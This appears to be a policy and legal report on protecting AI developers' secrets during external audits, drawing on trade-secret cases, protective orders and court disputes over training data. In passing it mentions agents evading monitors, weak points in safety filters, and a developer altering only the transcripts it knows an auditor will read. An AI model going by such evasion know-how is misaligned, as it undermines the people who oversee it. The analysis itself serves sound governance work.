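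Test questions lose their value once a model has trained on them, because the model may reproduce the answers without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. A leak can also spoil the test for its owner, whose next model may accidentally train on the questions if they reach the public web. Leaking a safety test does more than competitive harm, because a dangerous model could then pass it.

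In the best-known dispute over this problem, the evaluator had a secret to protect from the developer. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems written for Epoch AI. Earlier models had solved about 2 per cent. At about the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the work, and some of the mathematicians who contributed problems said they had not known. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, acknowledged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that it had not seen a separate set of problems.

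Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it measured a success rate of about 10 per cent, but it used a partly different set of problems, and OpenAI may have given the model more computing time in its own test. The released model also differed from the one announced in December. A comparison with unseen problems would be better evidence, though a small set can expose only large differences. With 50 problems and a true success rate of 25 per cent, the measured rate could easily be 12 percentage points too high or too low. The verbal agreement was a purpose limit, and Epoch AI had few ways to check whether OpenAI kept it.

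### Source code and training recipes

Source code is harder to copy than the recipe but easier than the weights. A million lines at 40 characters each come to 40 megabytes, or 40 days of notes at one megabyte a day. A rival would rarely want all of it, because much of the code works only with the developer's own computers and data. An experienced engineer who has read the important parts can rewrite them from memory in a different form.

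A training recipe is the set of choices that made a model turn out well, such as the order of the training stages or the way of scoring answers. Some of the most important choices can be described very briefly, such as GRPO, a training method that DeepSeek published in 2024. The older approach uses a second model to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times and rewards each answer according to how far it beats the group's average. If DeepSeek had kept GRPO secret, an auditor who read and understood that description could still have explained the idea to an engineer a year later, even without being allowed to copy any files.

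A recipe can also save a rival the cost of finding out what works. According to Epoch AI, AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, and MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, spend much more on them than on final training runs. A list of failed ideas would be nearly as useful as the recipe, and using it would leave no trace in the rival's product for a court to compare.

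A rival that learned everything about a model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and Epoch AI doubts that copied ideas can offset a tenfold shortage of computing power. Its estimate applies to companies that are short of chips. A rival with as many chips as the developer lacks only the idea, so it could gain more from a single sentence describing that idea than a company with fewer chips could from a thousand transcripts. Auditors are most likely to meet such rivals in their ordinary work, as clients or employers. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally transfer tacit knowledge between them.

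### Security documents

Security documents include plans of the developer's network, lists of who can reach which systems, and reports of weaknesses. They are of little use for building a model, but they can help someone reach the other records. The figure of 2,700 years to copy the weights holds only if the export cap works, and a single sentence describing a way around the cap could reduce that time to hours.

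An auditor could easily remember such a sentence, and could just as easily remember the weak points of a model's safety filters, which Charnock and colleagues say an auditor with access to the filters could learn. The developer can repair a weak point, which makes the information useless, but it has no such remedy for a training recipe. The developer faces less risk if the auditor reports any gap at once and sees the full network plan only when the question requires it.

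### How long a secret stays valuable

A limit has to hold only for as long as the secret is worth copying. The time open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, take to catch up with closed ones is a rough estimate of that period. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight and closed models for each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, using an index that combines many tests. The open models trailed by an average of four months if catching up means that the closed model's lead is too small to be statistically significant, and by six months if the open model has to score higher. Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

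Individual cases suggest similar time lags. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and several companies had reasoning models within months of o1, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs*. In May 2026 Amodei put China six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

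Epoch AI says its figure may understate the gap because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because closed developers don't always release their best models. Open models may also get good scores before they become useful in practice. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, and that only recent open models such as Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

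The figure also doesn't measure how long any particular secret stays useful. A rival can match a model's scores through distillation or its own discoveries without learning how the developer achieved them. A scoring method might stay useful for several generations of models. The comparison starts when a closed model is released, but an auditor may see the method months earlier. If the audit takes place six months before the release and rivals need four months after it to catch up, the auditor holds a useful secret for ten months. The lag of open models also doesn't measure how closely the leading closed developers follow one another.

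Stolen weights can remain dangerous after they lose their commercial value, since a criminal doesn't need the newest model. But if competition is the only concern, a cap that delays copying by a few years works about as well as one that delays it by millennia. A cap of one gigabyte a day would therefore be enough to protect the weights from rivals, since exporting a terabyte would take 2.7 years, but it would allow the 800,000 reasoning examples to be exported in 16 days. The developer would do better to set a separate cap for each kind of record, and to decide who may see the recipe at all.

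## Has access given for one purpose been used to compete, and what followed?

Companies have several times used access given for one job to compete with the owner of the secrets they saw, and US courts have made some of them pay more than $100 million. There is no publicly documented case of an AI auditor doing this. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by outside evaluators unlikely. They warn that auditors could carry knowledge between developers, but they support this with research on financial auditors and report no incident.

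The lack of known cases is weak evidence that the risk is small. Until recently, most AI auditors could only query a model, often for a few days, so they saw little that a rival would want. If an auditor had used a remembered idea in a later job, the developer would probably not know. Other industries have given outsiders deeper access for longer, and their disputes show how misuse happens and what an owner can recover.

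### Contractors with rival products

Tata Consultancy Services, a large Indian IT company, has lost two US cases over software it worked on for a client while it had a competing product.

Epic Systems sells software for medical records. In 2011 its largest customer, the healthcare group Kaiser Permanente, hired Tata to test Kaiser's version of that software. Tata had its own records product, Med Mantra, which it sold mainly in India. Epic knew about the conflict and repeatedly refused to give Tata's staff full access to UserWeb, the portal where it kept manuals, updates and confidential documents. Kaiser required Tata's staff to work in its US offices or at approved centres abroad. A firewall at those centres cut their Kaiser computers off from the internet and from Tata's email.

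Tata employees got around these controls with one login. While working for another contractor, Ramesh Gajaram had told Epic that he was a Kaiser employee, and Epic had given him full access to the portal. The login still worked when he joined Tata, and he shared it. From 2012 to 2014, dozens of Tata employees used the portal without permission and downloaded more than 6,000 documents, 1,600 of them unique, with over 150,000 pages in total. Some of the documents described a laboratory module that Kaiser didn't license. This account comes from the Seventh Circuit's opinion, which is an appendix to Epic Systems' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2021).

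Philip Guionnet, the Tata manager responsible for the Kaiser account, exposed the misuse. In early 2014 he saw a demonstration of Med Mantra and was "astounded" by how much it had improved. A colleague then showed him a spreadsheet that compared it with Epic's software. Guionnet confronted Tata's president, who moved him off the account instead of investigating. In June 2014 Guionnet reported his concerns to Tata, Kaiser and Epic. Several Tata employees lied to Kaiser's investigators.

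In 2016 a jury awarded Epic $940 million:

- $140 million was for Tata's use of a shorter, 11-page version of the spreadsheet, which listed 33 modules and compared the functions of the two products.
- $100 million was for other uses of the documents. The trial judge struck this out because Epic had not proved any specific use.
- $700 million was punitive. The judge cut it to $280 million, the most that state law allowed, and the appeals court then capped it at the $140 million that Epic received in compensation.

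The Supreme Court declined to hear Tata's appeal in November 2023, nine years after Epic sued. That left Tata owing $280 million in total, according to IPWatchdog (2023).

Epic lost the $100 million even though it had shown that Tata took thousands of documents. Guionnet testified that he knew Epic's information had gone into Med Mantra, but he couldn't remember how he knew. Tata had failed to keep logs that would have shown who opened the portal and when. The judge told jurors that if Tata had destroyed evidence in bad faith, they could assume the evidence would have helped Epic. The appeals court still found no proof that Tata had used anything beyond what was in the spreadsheet.

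Tata Consultancy Services said in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2023) that its staff had downloaded the documents to serve Kaiser and that the spreadsheet was the only unauthorised use. It also dated the 11-page version to spring 2014. If so, that version can't explain an improvement that Guionnet had already seen in February. But the appeals court upheld the award on the broader ground that a jury could reasonably conclude Epic's information gave Tata a head start in deciding how to enter the US market.

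The second case is closer to an audit, because Tata had permission to work with the secrets. Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) licensed two insurance programs to the insurer Transamerica, which hired Tata in 2013 to maintain them. An agreement between CSC and Transamerica let Tata copy and use the software "solely for the benefit of" Transamerica. Tata also wanted to bring its own insurance platform, BaNCS, to the United States. It used CSC's confidential information to prepare a bid and won a $2.6 billion contract to move Transamerica's policies to BaNCS. It also hired more than 2,200 of Transamerica's staff, some of whom had maintained CSC's programs.

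CSC began to object in February 2018. Transamerica replied that it had seen no sign of misuse, and Tata assured Transamerica that it was not building BaNCS with CSC's information. In March 2019 Tata employees exchanged emails containing extracts from CSC's source code and manuals, which the BaNCS team was using to work out how one program calculated a rate of return. They mistakenly copied in a CSC employee who had a Transamerica email address. CSC sued later that year.

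The Fifth Circuit appeals court ruled for CSC in November 2025. Its opinion, *Computer Sciences Corporation v. Tata Consultancy Services Limited* (Higginson, 2025), rejected Tata's argument that it could use the software in any way that also served Transamerica. Under the agreement, a contractor could gain fees, experience and a better reputation, but it could not use CSC's secrets to build a competing platform. Permission from Transamerica would not have helped Tata, because Transamerica had no right to grant it. Tata was liable even though it had never signed a contract with CSC. An auditor's subcontractor could be liable to a developer in the same way.

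The purpose limit gave CSC a strong case in court but did not stop the copying. The trial court ordered Tata to pay $56 million in compensation and $112 million in exemplary damages, which punish deliberate wrongdoing. It also issued an injunction barring employees who had seen the secrets from working on Tata's US software for 18 months, starting years after the harm. The Fifth Circuit upheld the payments but told the trial court to narrow the injunction. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on June 15, 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Allows Circuit Split to Persist, Leaving Intact Avoided-Cost Damages Theory* (2026).

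### What a copied secret is worth

After a rival copies a secret, the owner often still has it and may have lost few sales. Courts then have to decide whether the rival should pay its avoided costs, meaning what it would have spent to develop the same thing itself.

Epic had spent about $306 million developing the modules that the spreadsheet covered. Its expert subtracted the cost of code that Tata never received and an allowance for ageing technology, which left about $200 million. Tata's expert replied that engineers in India cost 30 to 40 per cent less. Taking 30 per cent off gives $140 million, the amount the jury awarded.

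| Case | Lost profits in the original award | Avoided costs in the original award | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic v. Tata | None | $140 million | Upheld, with $140 million in punitive damages |
| CSC v. Tata | None | $56 million | Upheld, with $112 million in exemplary damages |
| Syntel v. TriZetto | None | $285 million | Struck out, then $70 million for lost profits after a second trial |

Syntel, a contractor, improved healthcare software for TriZetto. In 2014 Syntel's competitor Cognizant bought TriZetto, and the relationship between Syntel and TriZetto broke down. Syntel sued over the contract, and TriZetto countered that Syntel had used its access to TriZetto's secrets to compete (IPWatchdog, 2023). The jury found that Syntel had misused 104 trade secrets, according to Justia's *Syntel Sterling Best Shores Mauritius, Ltd., et al. v. The TriZetto Grp* (2023). Syntel had been assembling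 a library of these secrets for future work, but TriZetto could identify only one job for another customer in which Syntel had used them. TriZetto's expert estimated that TriZetto lost $8.5 million in profits on that job, from which Syntel earned $823,899.

In 2023 the Second Circuit agreed that Syntel had misused the secrets but struck out the award for avoided costs. IP Update's *No Lost Value Damages Despite Trade Secret Misappropriation* lists the court's reasons: the secrets had kept their value, Syntel had not developed its own products from them, and an injunction prevented it from using them again. The IPWatchdog article expressed surprise that the judges had not left the matter to the jury. Farella's *Recovering Avoided Costs as Damages (Part 2)* reports that the second damages trial produced the $70 million judgment.

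The Fifth Circuit disagreed with part of this reasoning. Higginson gives the example of a company that avoids $1 million in costs by using a stolen secret and goes on using it. Making the company pay $1 million puts it where it would have been if it had done the work honestly, whether or not the secret's owner lost anything. But in that case it would also own the result. A court therefore could not make Tata pay the cost of developing BaNCS and also stop using it. The Fifth Circuit let Tata keep using the version it had developed with the secrets but kept the ban on using the secrets themselves.

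Lawyers disagree about how widely the Fifth Circuit's view applies. Farella counts the Seventh Circuit among the courts that allow avoided costs, while Faegre Drinker counts it among those that require further harm to the owner. Epic's case can't settle the question for federal law, because the Seventh Circuit applied Wisconsin law.

Avoided costs could be the most useful measure of damages for an AI developer, because copying a training recipe saves a rival many experiments. The developer would have to estimate which experiments the rival avoided. In the Fifth Circuit, the rival might pay what those experiments would have cost and still keep its model.

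The largest recent award involved access given to a prospective buyer. The oil company Phillips 66 examined a small fuel retailer, Propel Fuels, then dropped the deal and entered the same market. A California jury awarded Propel $605 million, and a judge added $195 million in July 2025, according to IPWatchdog's *Trade Secret Misappropriation* (2025).

### Secrets taken from regulators and governments

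In the KPMG case, the company under inspection obtained confidential information about the inspections. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the work of US audit firms, and KPMG had done badly in its inspections. From 2015 to February 2017, senior KPMG staff obtained lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. They also obtained the criteria for choosing audits and the areas inspectors would focus on, according to Debevoise (2019). KPMG staff then revised the files of audits they had already completed so that inspectors would find fewer faults.

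Two PCAOB officials had moved to KPMG, and a third leaked confidential data while he was looking for work there, according to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*. Prosecutors claimed that one of the two who moved also passed on information before leaving the PCAOB and got more from a former colleague afterwards, Bloomberg Law reported. KPMG said an internal source alerted it to the leak.

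In June 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and agreed to pay $50 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. According to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), an independent consultant would also review the firm's ethics controls. Mondaq's *Accounting Firm Settles SEC Charges of Using Stolen Data* reports that KPMG used another firm's confidential information for business advantage, but the SEC's announcement does not mention this.

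The criminal cases failed. A jury convicted David Middendorf, a KPMG partner, and Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspections leader, in 2019. The fraud charges required the inspection plans to be "property", but in 2023 prosecutors conceded that they were not, because they had value only in the "exercise of regulatory power", according to Law360's *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*. Bloomberg Law's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reports that judges later threw out the convictions of four others.

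A developer's training recipe has commercial value, so a prosecutor would not face quite the same problem. A government auditor's test plan is more like the PCAOB's lists. If the developer in the monitoring example learned in advance which transcripts the auditor would read, it could alter only those. A government auditor would be unwise to rely on fraud law to prevent this.

PwC Australia used confidential government information to offer a service to clients. Peter Collins, a partner in the firm, advised the Australian Treasury on laws against tax avoidance by multinationals. He signed confidentiality agreements but shared what he learned with colleagues, and PwC approached multinationals with ways to limit the impact of a law that took effect in January 2016. That year, the tax office noticed that companies were restructuring to avoid the law.

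The formal penalties were light. The Tax Practitioners Board, which registers tax advisers, removed Collins from its register for two years and ordered PwC to train its staff on conflicts of interest. The commercial damage was far greater once the case became public in January 2023. After a Senate committee released internal emails that May, PwC's chief executive stepped down and the firm sold its government consulting business for one Australian dollar. An auditor that depends on a few AI developers for its income could suffer a similar loss. That gives it a strong reason not to misuse their records, though the threat is weaker if misuse takes seven years to become public.

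### A change of ownership

Customers may leave a supplier even without evidence of misuse. In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest about $14 billion in Scale AI for a 49 per cent stake, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work for Meta. Scale prepared training data for several competing developers, so its staff handled tasks and instructions that could show what a customer's next model was being trained to do.

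Within days of Meta's investment in Scale, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. OpenAI also ended its work with Scale, though it said it had already been reducing that work. Scale promised to remain independent and protect its customers' data, but customers had no good way to check that it did. Nobody has shown that Meta received any of that data through the investment.

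Scale was a supplier, not an auditor, but an auditor's ownership can change just as quickly. The auditor would normally still have a duty of confidentiality after a sale, but its new owner might have much more to gain from the secrets than the old one. A developer that chose an independent auditor could be showing its logs to a competitor's subsidiary within months. A personnel limit can address this by requiring the auditor to disclose any planned investment by a rival, and by letting the developer suspend access and recover its records before the deal closes, though the auditor's staff would still know what they had already learned.

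### Rivals that share an auditor

Financial auditors often see the secrets of competing companies, and accounting researchers have studied how clients react. In *Proprietary Information Spillovers and Supplier Choice* (2015), Daniel Aobdia found that companies with more valuable secrets were less likely to share an audit firm with their rivals. In *Client Concerns about Information Spillovers from Sharing Audit Partners* (2022), Jung Koo Kang, Clive Lennox and Vivek Pandey found a similar reluctance to share an audit partner, the person who leads an audit. Charnock and colleagues cite this research to support their warning.

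These findings are evidence that companies fear leaks to rivals through a shared auditor. The fear is probably substantial, since companies also have a good reason to choose the same auditor, which is that a firm already auditing their industry knows it better. But a count of shared auditors can't show how often secrets pass between clients, because a company can avoid a rival's auditor even if no secret has ever leaked.

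Research on takeovers comes closer to measuring whether information leaks through auditors. In *Shared Auditors in Mergers and Acquisitions* (2016), Dan Dhaliwal and colleagues found that the buyer and the target had the same audit firm in nearly a quarter of acquisitions of public companies. Buyers in these deals paid a smaller premium over the market price, especially when the same local office audited both companies. The auditor may have passed information from the target to the buyer. But a shared auditor might also make the two companies' accounts easier to compare, which would reduce uncertainty without any breach of confidence. Even if secrets did leak, their effect on takeover prices is poor evidence about whether rivals copy products.

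AI developers may find it harder than other companies to avoid sharing an auditor with a rival, because few organisations can audit a frontier model. A developer that fears leaks might give the auditor less access, which would weaken the audit even if the auditor had never revealed anything.

### Remedies and proof

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a court can order a company to stop using a secret and to pay for the owner's losses and any further gain the company made, or to pay a reasonable royalty instead. If the company acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can add exemplary damages of up to twice the compensation, as a court did in CSC's case. The EU directive also provides for injunctions and damages, but leaves criminal penalties to the member states.

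US law also makes stealing a trade secret a crime, with up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. According to the indictment, he copied text from internal files into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Ding was an employee, but an auditor allowed to take notes could do the same. Limits on how auditors handle records should therefore cover the notes they take away as well as the files.

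Legal remedies usually arrive too late to protect an AI secret that stays valuable for less than a year. The Supreme Court ended Epic's case nine years after it began and CSC's after about seven. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but only if the owner already has good evidence.

Owners rarely found evidence of misuse through their own controls. CSC learned of it from a misaddressed email, and Epic from a manager at Tata who spoke up. Once Epic knew where to look, it could determine how many documents Tata had downloaded. Records of what an auditor opened are therefore useful even if they don't reveal misuse by themselves.

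A developer that sues must also overcome the defence of independent invention. Suppose it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a former auditor gave a rival its method for scoring answers, and then learns that the rival uses the same method. Suppose also that a rival that received the method would certainly use it. If 40 per cent of capable teams would have arrived at the method on their own, the chance of a leak rises to only about 12 per cent. If only 2 per cent would have, it rises to about 72 per cent. In a US civil case, the developer has to show that misuse is more likely than not.

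Similarity alone is therefore useful evidence of copying only when an idea is unusual. Capable AI teams often reach similar results within months of each other, so many of the most valuable ideas will not be unusual enough. Tata's employees left emails, downloads and a spreadsheet, but an auditor who explained a scoring method to a new colleague over lunch would leave no comparable evidence.

A rival can better protect itself by keeping dated records of its research and by separating former auditors from the team working on the same problem. Tata had a separate team for BaNCS, based mostly in India, but staff who knew CSC's programs sent that team source code and manuals. The separation has to cover conversations and files as well as team assignments.

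### Contracts that let people use what they remember

Some confidentiality agreements contain a residuals clause, which typically lets the recipient use ideas and know-how that its staff retain in unaided memory after authorised access to confidential information. Many versions exclude anything memorised on purpose, and they usually give the recipient no licence to the owner's patents or copyrights.

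Large technology companies understandably want such a clause because their engineers meet many outside firms, and a company can't easily prove that a later idea wasn't influenced by one of those meetings. Auditors have a similar problem. An auditor that learns at one developer how agents evade a monitor will look for the same weakness at the next, and forbidding this would make every later audit worse.

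The usual wording of a residuals clause would still give away too much. Under US law, using a secret obtained in confidence is misappropriation only if the owner has not consented, and such a clause can amount to consent. It would pose little risk to the developer's weights or source code, but it could remove legal protection for a memorised training recipe.

A narrower clause could let auditors use their general skills and their knowledge of how monitoring fails, while expressly excluding the developer's training methods, settings and unreleased plans. It could allow them to use that knowledge in other audits but not to build models. The Fifth Circuit made a similar distinction when it accepted that Tata could gain experience from its work but not a competing platform. Some ideas would still be hard to classify, so a developer that considers one decisive has good reason to keep it out of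 the audit unless the auditor's question depends on it.

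## How do courts let outsiders read a company's secrets without using them?

US courts use protective orders, in which a judge sets out who may read one side's confidential documents in a lawsuit and what they may use them for. A developer can keep its most valuable idea out of a voluntary audit, but a company in a lawsuit often can't withhold its secrets. During discovery, the stage before trial when each side must give the other relevant evidence, it may have to show its source code to its closest competitor's lawyers.

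Many courts publish a model order that the two sides can adapt. The Northern District of California, which covers San Francisco and Silicon Valley, has one for cases about patents and trade secrets, the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information*. In patent cases this model applies automatically unless the judge enters a different order, according to a ruling from that court.

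### From marking to destruction

The model order's first rule is that the side receiving documents may use them only to prosecute, defend or settle that lawsuit. The other rules make misuse less likely and easier to trace.

1. The owner marks the pages that contain secrets. "Confidential" is the lower label. The higher one, "attorneys' eyes only", is for material so sensitive that showing it to the other side would create a substantial risk of serious harm, which milder measures couldn't avoid. The order forbids mass or routine marking, and a judge can penalise an owner who ignores this.
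2. The other side may challenge a label. The two sides must then discuss it within 14 days, by voice and not just in writing. If they still disagree, the owner has to ask the judge to keep the label, within 21 days of the challenge at the latest. An owner who misses the deadline loses the label, and one who meets it still has to persuade the judge.
3. Only a few people may read "attorneys' eyes only" material, mainly the other side's outside lawyers, its approved experts and the court. Its managers and engineers may not. The order can make an exception for an in-house lawyer who has no part in competitive decisions, but not for source code.
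4. Before an expert reads this material, the owner receives the expert's CV, the name of their employer, and a list of everyone who has paid for their work in the field in the past five years. The owner has 14 days to object. If the two sides can't agree, the judge decides, and the owner has to prove that the risk of harm outweighs the other side's need.
5. Within 60 days of the end of the case, the other side returns or destroys the material, including any summaries, and certifies in writing that it has done so. Its lawyers may keep an archive of court papers and experts' work. The duty of confidentiality has no end date.

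Each expert also signs a promise to obey the order. By signing, the expert accepts the court's authority even after the case ends and acknowledges that the court could punish a breach as contempt.

A company that wants to keep a confidentiality label on a document or exclude an expert must justify that to a judge. Otherwise, it could mark everything "attorneys' eyes only" and reject every competent expert.

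A protective order can stop a company from reading a report it paid its own expert to write. If the report draws on the other side's source code, the company's lawyers may have to redact it before showing it to their client, or withhold it altogether, according to *Source Code Protective Orders* (2019) by DisputeSoft, a firm that supplies expert witnesses.

### The test of competitive decisionmaking

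Courts decide who is too close to a competitor by looking at what the person does. The test comes from the Federal Circuit's *U.S. Steel Corporation v. United States* (1984), a dispute over steel imports. US Steel wanted its in-house lawyers to read confidential information from foreign exporters. The trial court accepted that these lawyers took no part in competitive decisions, but it refused because it thought employees were more likely than outside lawyers to disclose something by accident and might later move into other jobs at the company.

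The appeals court rejected this reasoning. It pointed out that some outside lawyers sit on their clients' boards, and that in-house lawyers face the same professional penalties as outside lawyers. A judge therefore has to examine each lawyer's own activities and relationship with the client. The risk is highest for a lawyer involved in "competitive decisionmaking", which means advising on or taking part in decisions, such as pricing or product design, that the client makes in light of similar information about a competitor.

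The Ninth Circuit applied this test in *Brown Bag Software v. Symantec Corp* (1992). Brown Bag claimed that a Symantec outlining program infringed its copyright. Symantec disclosed the program's source code, its development plans and the names of the people who had tested it, but only to Brown Bag's outside lawyers. Those lawyers then withdrew, and a newly hired in-house lawyer took over.

A magistrate judge refused to let Brown Bag's in-house lawyer read Symantec's documents. Brown Bag could hire an independent consultant to read them and say which ones the lawyer needed, and the lawyer would then have to ask the court for each item. Brown Bag argued that this stopped it from making its case. The appeals court weighed that harm against the risk that the lawyer would accidentally reveal Symantec's secrets, and it upheld the restriction. Because he was Brown Bag's legal adviser, he would have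 had to refuse to advise the company on contracts, hiring and marketing to avoid drawing on what he had read.

GAO, the federal audit office that hears companies' complaints about US government contract awards, uses the test too. It lets support staff see protected material only if they aren't involved in competitive decisionmaking.

An AI developer could apply the same test to each member of an audit team. A consultant who also designs AI agents for a rival would fail it, while a colleague at the same firm who only runs safety tests might pass. That would be fairer than rejecting a whole firm and would leave more people able to do the audit.

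But the definition causes trouble when an auditor checks several developers. Suppose the auditor reads one developer's monitoring code and then advises another on how to repair its monitor. A strict reading would forbid this, because it is advice on product design in light of similar information about a competitor. An audit agreement would have to say whether the auditor may tell the second developer how to close a gap in its monitor, or only that the gap exists.

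### Bars on later work

Courts sometimes forbid people who have read a company's secrets from doing certain kinds of work afterwards, because even a careful reader can't forget a secret at will. The Federal Circuit's *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010) quotes an earlier judgment on how hard it is for the human mind "to compartmentalize and selectively suppress information once learned".

The most common version is the patent prosecution bar. Patent prosecution means applying for patents and negotiating their wording with the patent office. In *Deutsche Bank*, a company called Island had sued the bank over three patents on a banking service. Island had 19 related applications pending, at least 15 of them unpublished. A lawyer who had read the bank's confidential documents could have worded these applications to cover the bank's products. The magistrate judge barred Island's other trial lawyers from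 patent prosecution but exempted its lead lawyer, Charles Macedo.

The appeals court told the trial court to reconsider the exemption and set two standards:

- A company that wants a bar must show that four things reasonably match the risk: the information that triggers the bar, the activities it forbids, its length and the subjects it covers.
- A lawyer's client that wants an exemption must show that the lawyer's patent work is unlikely to involve competitive decisionmaking on the subject of the lawsuit. It must also show that losing the lawyer would harm it more than an accidental use of the secrets would harm the other side.

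For example, the Federal Circuit said that financial data would not normally justify a bar, but information about unreleased technology could. It also said that lawyers who only file paperwork pose little risk, while those who decide what a patent should cover pose much more.

An interim order in that case set a bar that would last until one year after the lawsuit ended. The Californian model order suggests two years. Both periods start when the case ends, including any appeals. In a lawsuit as long as Epic's nine-year case against Tata, a lawyer who read the documents at the start could be barred for 11 years under the model order.

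A development bar forbids people who have seen a company's secrets from working on competing products. It is the closest legal equivalent to a cooling-off period for auditors. The model order doesn't include one. In a footnote, the Northern District of California suggests only that a judge may restrict an expert's other work until the case ends, if that work could foreseeably lead to misuse. Companies that negotiate their own orders sometimes add a development bar, often for one or two years after the case, but no rule sets the length. CSC won a similar 18-month ban against Tata's staff, but only after the misuse had happened.

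The *Deutsche Bank* standard would be a sensible rule for audits because it ties the bar to what a person actually read. An auditor who saw only totals of computing use would need no bar. One who studied a developer's training code might agree not to design a rival's training methods for a year, but could keep auditing. A year is longer than open models have recently lagged behind closed ones, though some training methods may stay valuable for longer.

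### Reading source code

The model order has special rules for source code, which is easy to copy and hard to replace once a rival has it. The owner puts the code on a secure computer that sits in a locked-down room and has no connection to the internet or other computers. Reviewers may search and read the code there during business hours but may not copy any of it onto a device.

Reviewers can ask for paper copies of limited parts of the code if they need them for court filings, expert reports or testimony, but not simply because paper is easier to read. The owner can dispute how much they request. Reviewers must keep the paper in a locked area, may not scan it, and must record the name of everyone who inspects the code, on paper or electronically. An optional rule also requires them to record the date and time of each visit.

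The owner may watch the reviewers, but only to make sure they don't copy, record or transmit the code. An audit agreement needs the same limit on monitoring, because a developer that could see every search would learn which problems the auditor suspected.

The source-code rules don't mention handwritten notes, but notes that contain information from the code still count as protected material, and the reviewers would have to return or destroy them at the end unless an exception applied. Returning or destroying notes would not protect a training recipe short enough to remember.

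### Training data in the copyright cases

Lawyers adapted the source-code room when authors and newspapers sued OpenAI for training its models on their work. In a California case, OpenAI and a group of authors agreed in September 2024 on a protocol for inspecting training data. The authors' lawyers and experts could examine the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secure computer without internet access. They had to show identification and sign a visitors' log, and they could not bring recording devices into the room. They could take notes, but not copy training data into them.

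Training data is too large to read through as reviewers would source code, so they need software to search it, and the search results themselves become evidence. In *The New York Times*' case, OpenAI provided two virtual machines (separate computers simulated on shared hardware) for this. The newspapers' side spent more than 150 hours searching the data in November 2024. OpenAI engineers then erased the search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the files, but not their names or folders, so the newspapers could no longer use them to show where their articles appeared in the training data.

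The newspapers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a settings change the newspapers had requested. Whoever was at fault, a reviewer who isn't allowed to take copies depends on the owner to preserve the reviewer's own work. An auditor in that position should have a backup that the developer can't alter, even if it stays in the developer's building.

### Twenty million chat logs

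The newspapers also wanted ChatGPT conversations so they could find out how often the model reproduced their articles. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of these logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The newspapers asked for 120 million in July 2025, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. The sample covered conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025).

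The newspapers accepted that number but disagreed with OpenAI about what it had to hand over. OpenAI said more than 99.99 per cent of the sample had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) proposed to search the sample, partly by looking for strings of words that matched the newspapers' articles, and to hand over only what it found. It also argued that handing over the whole sample would invade its users' privacy.

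On November 7, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs. She refused to reconsider in early December because OpenAI had brought no new facts and had not shown how users were at risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that she also wondered why OpenAI had removed personal details from all the logs if it never meant to hand them over.

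OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, and in the same filing objected to giving the logs to a second group of plaintiffs (OpenAI, *Memorandum of Law*, 2025). Wang ruled that OpenAI had to comply in the meantime, writing that merely filing objections does not relieve a party of its duty to obey (quoted in MLex, *OpenAI must turn over 20m ChatGPT conversations, US magistrate judge reiterates*, 2025).

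Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026. He found that users had enough protection because the sample was much smaller than the one first requested, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and the protective order already limited who could read the logs. He also accepted that conversations without any newspaper text could matter to OpenAI's defence of fair use, which permits some copying without a licence.

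The same dispute arises in monitoring audits over who picks the transcripts. A search for matching text finds only what its designer thought to look for, so it would miss a close paraphrase, for example. The full sample also shows how common a type of answer is. One that occurs once in a million conversations should turn up about 20 times. The judges gave the reviewers a sample of all the conversations and relied on other limits to protect it.

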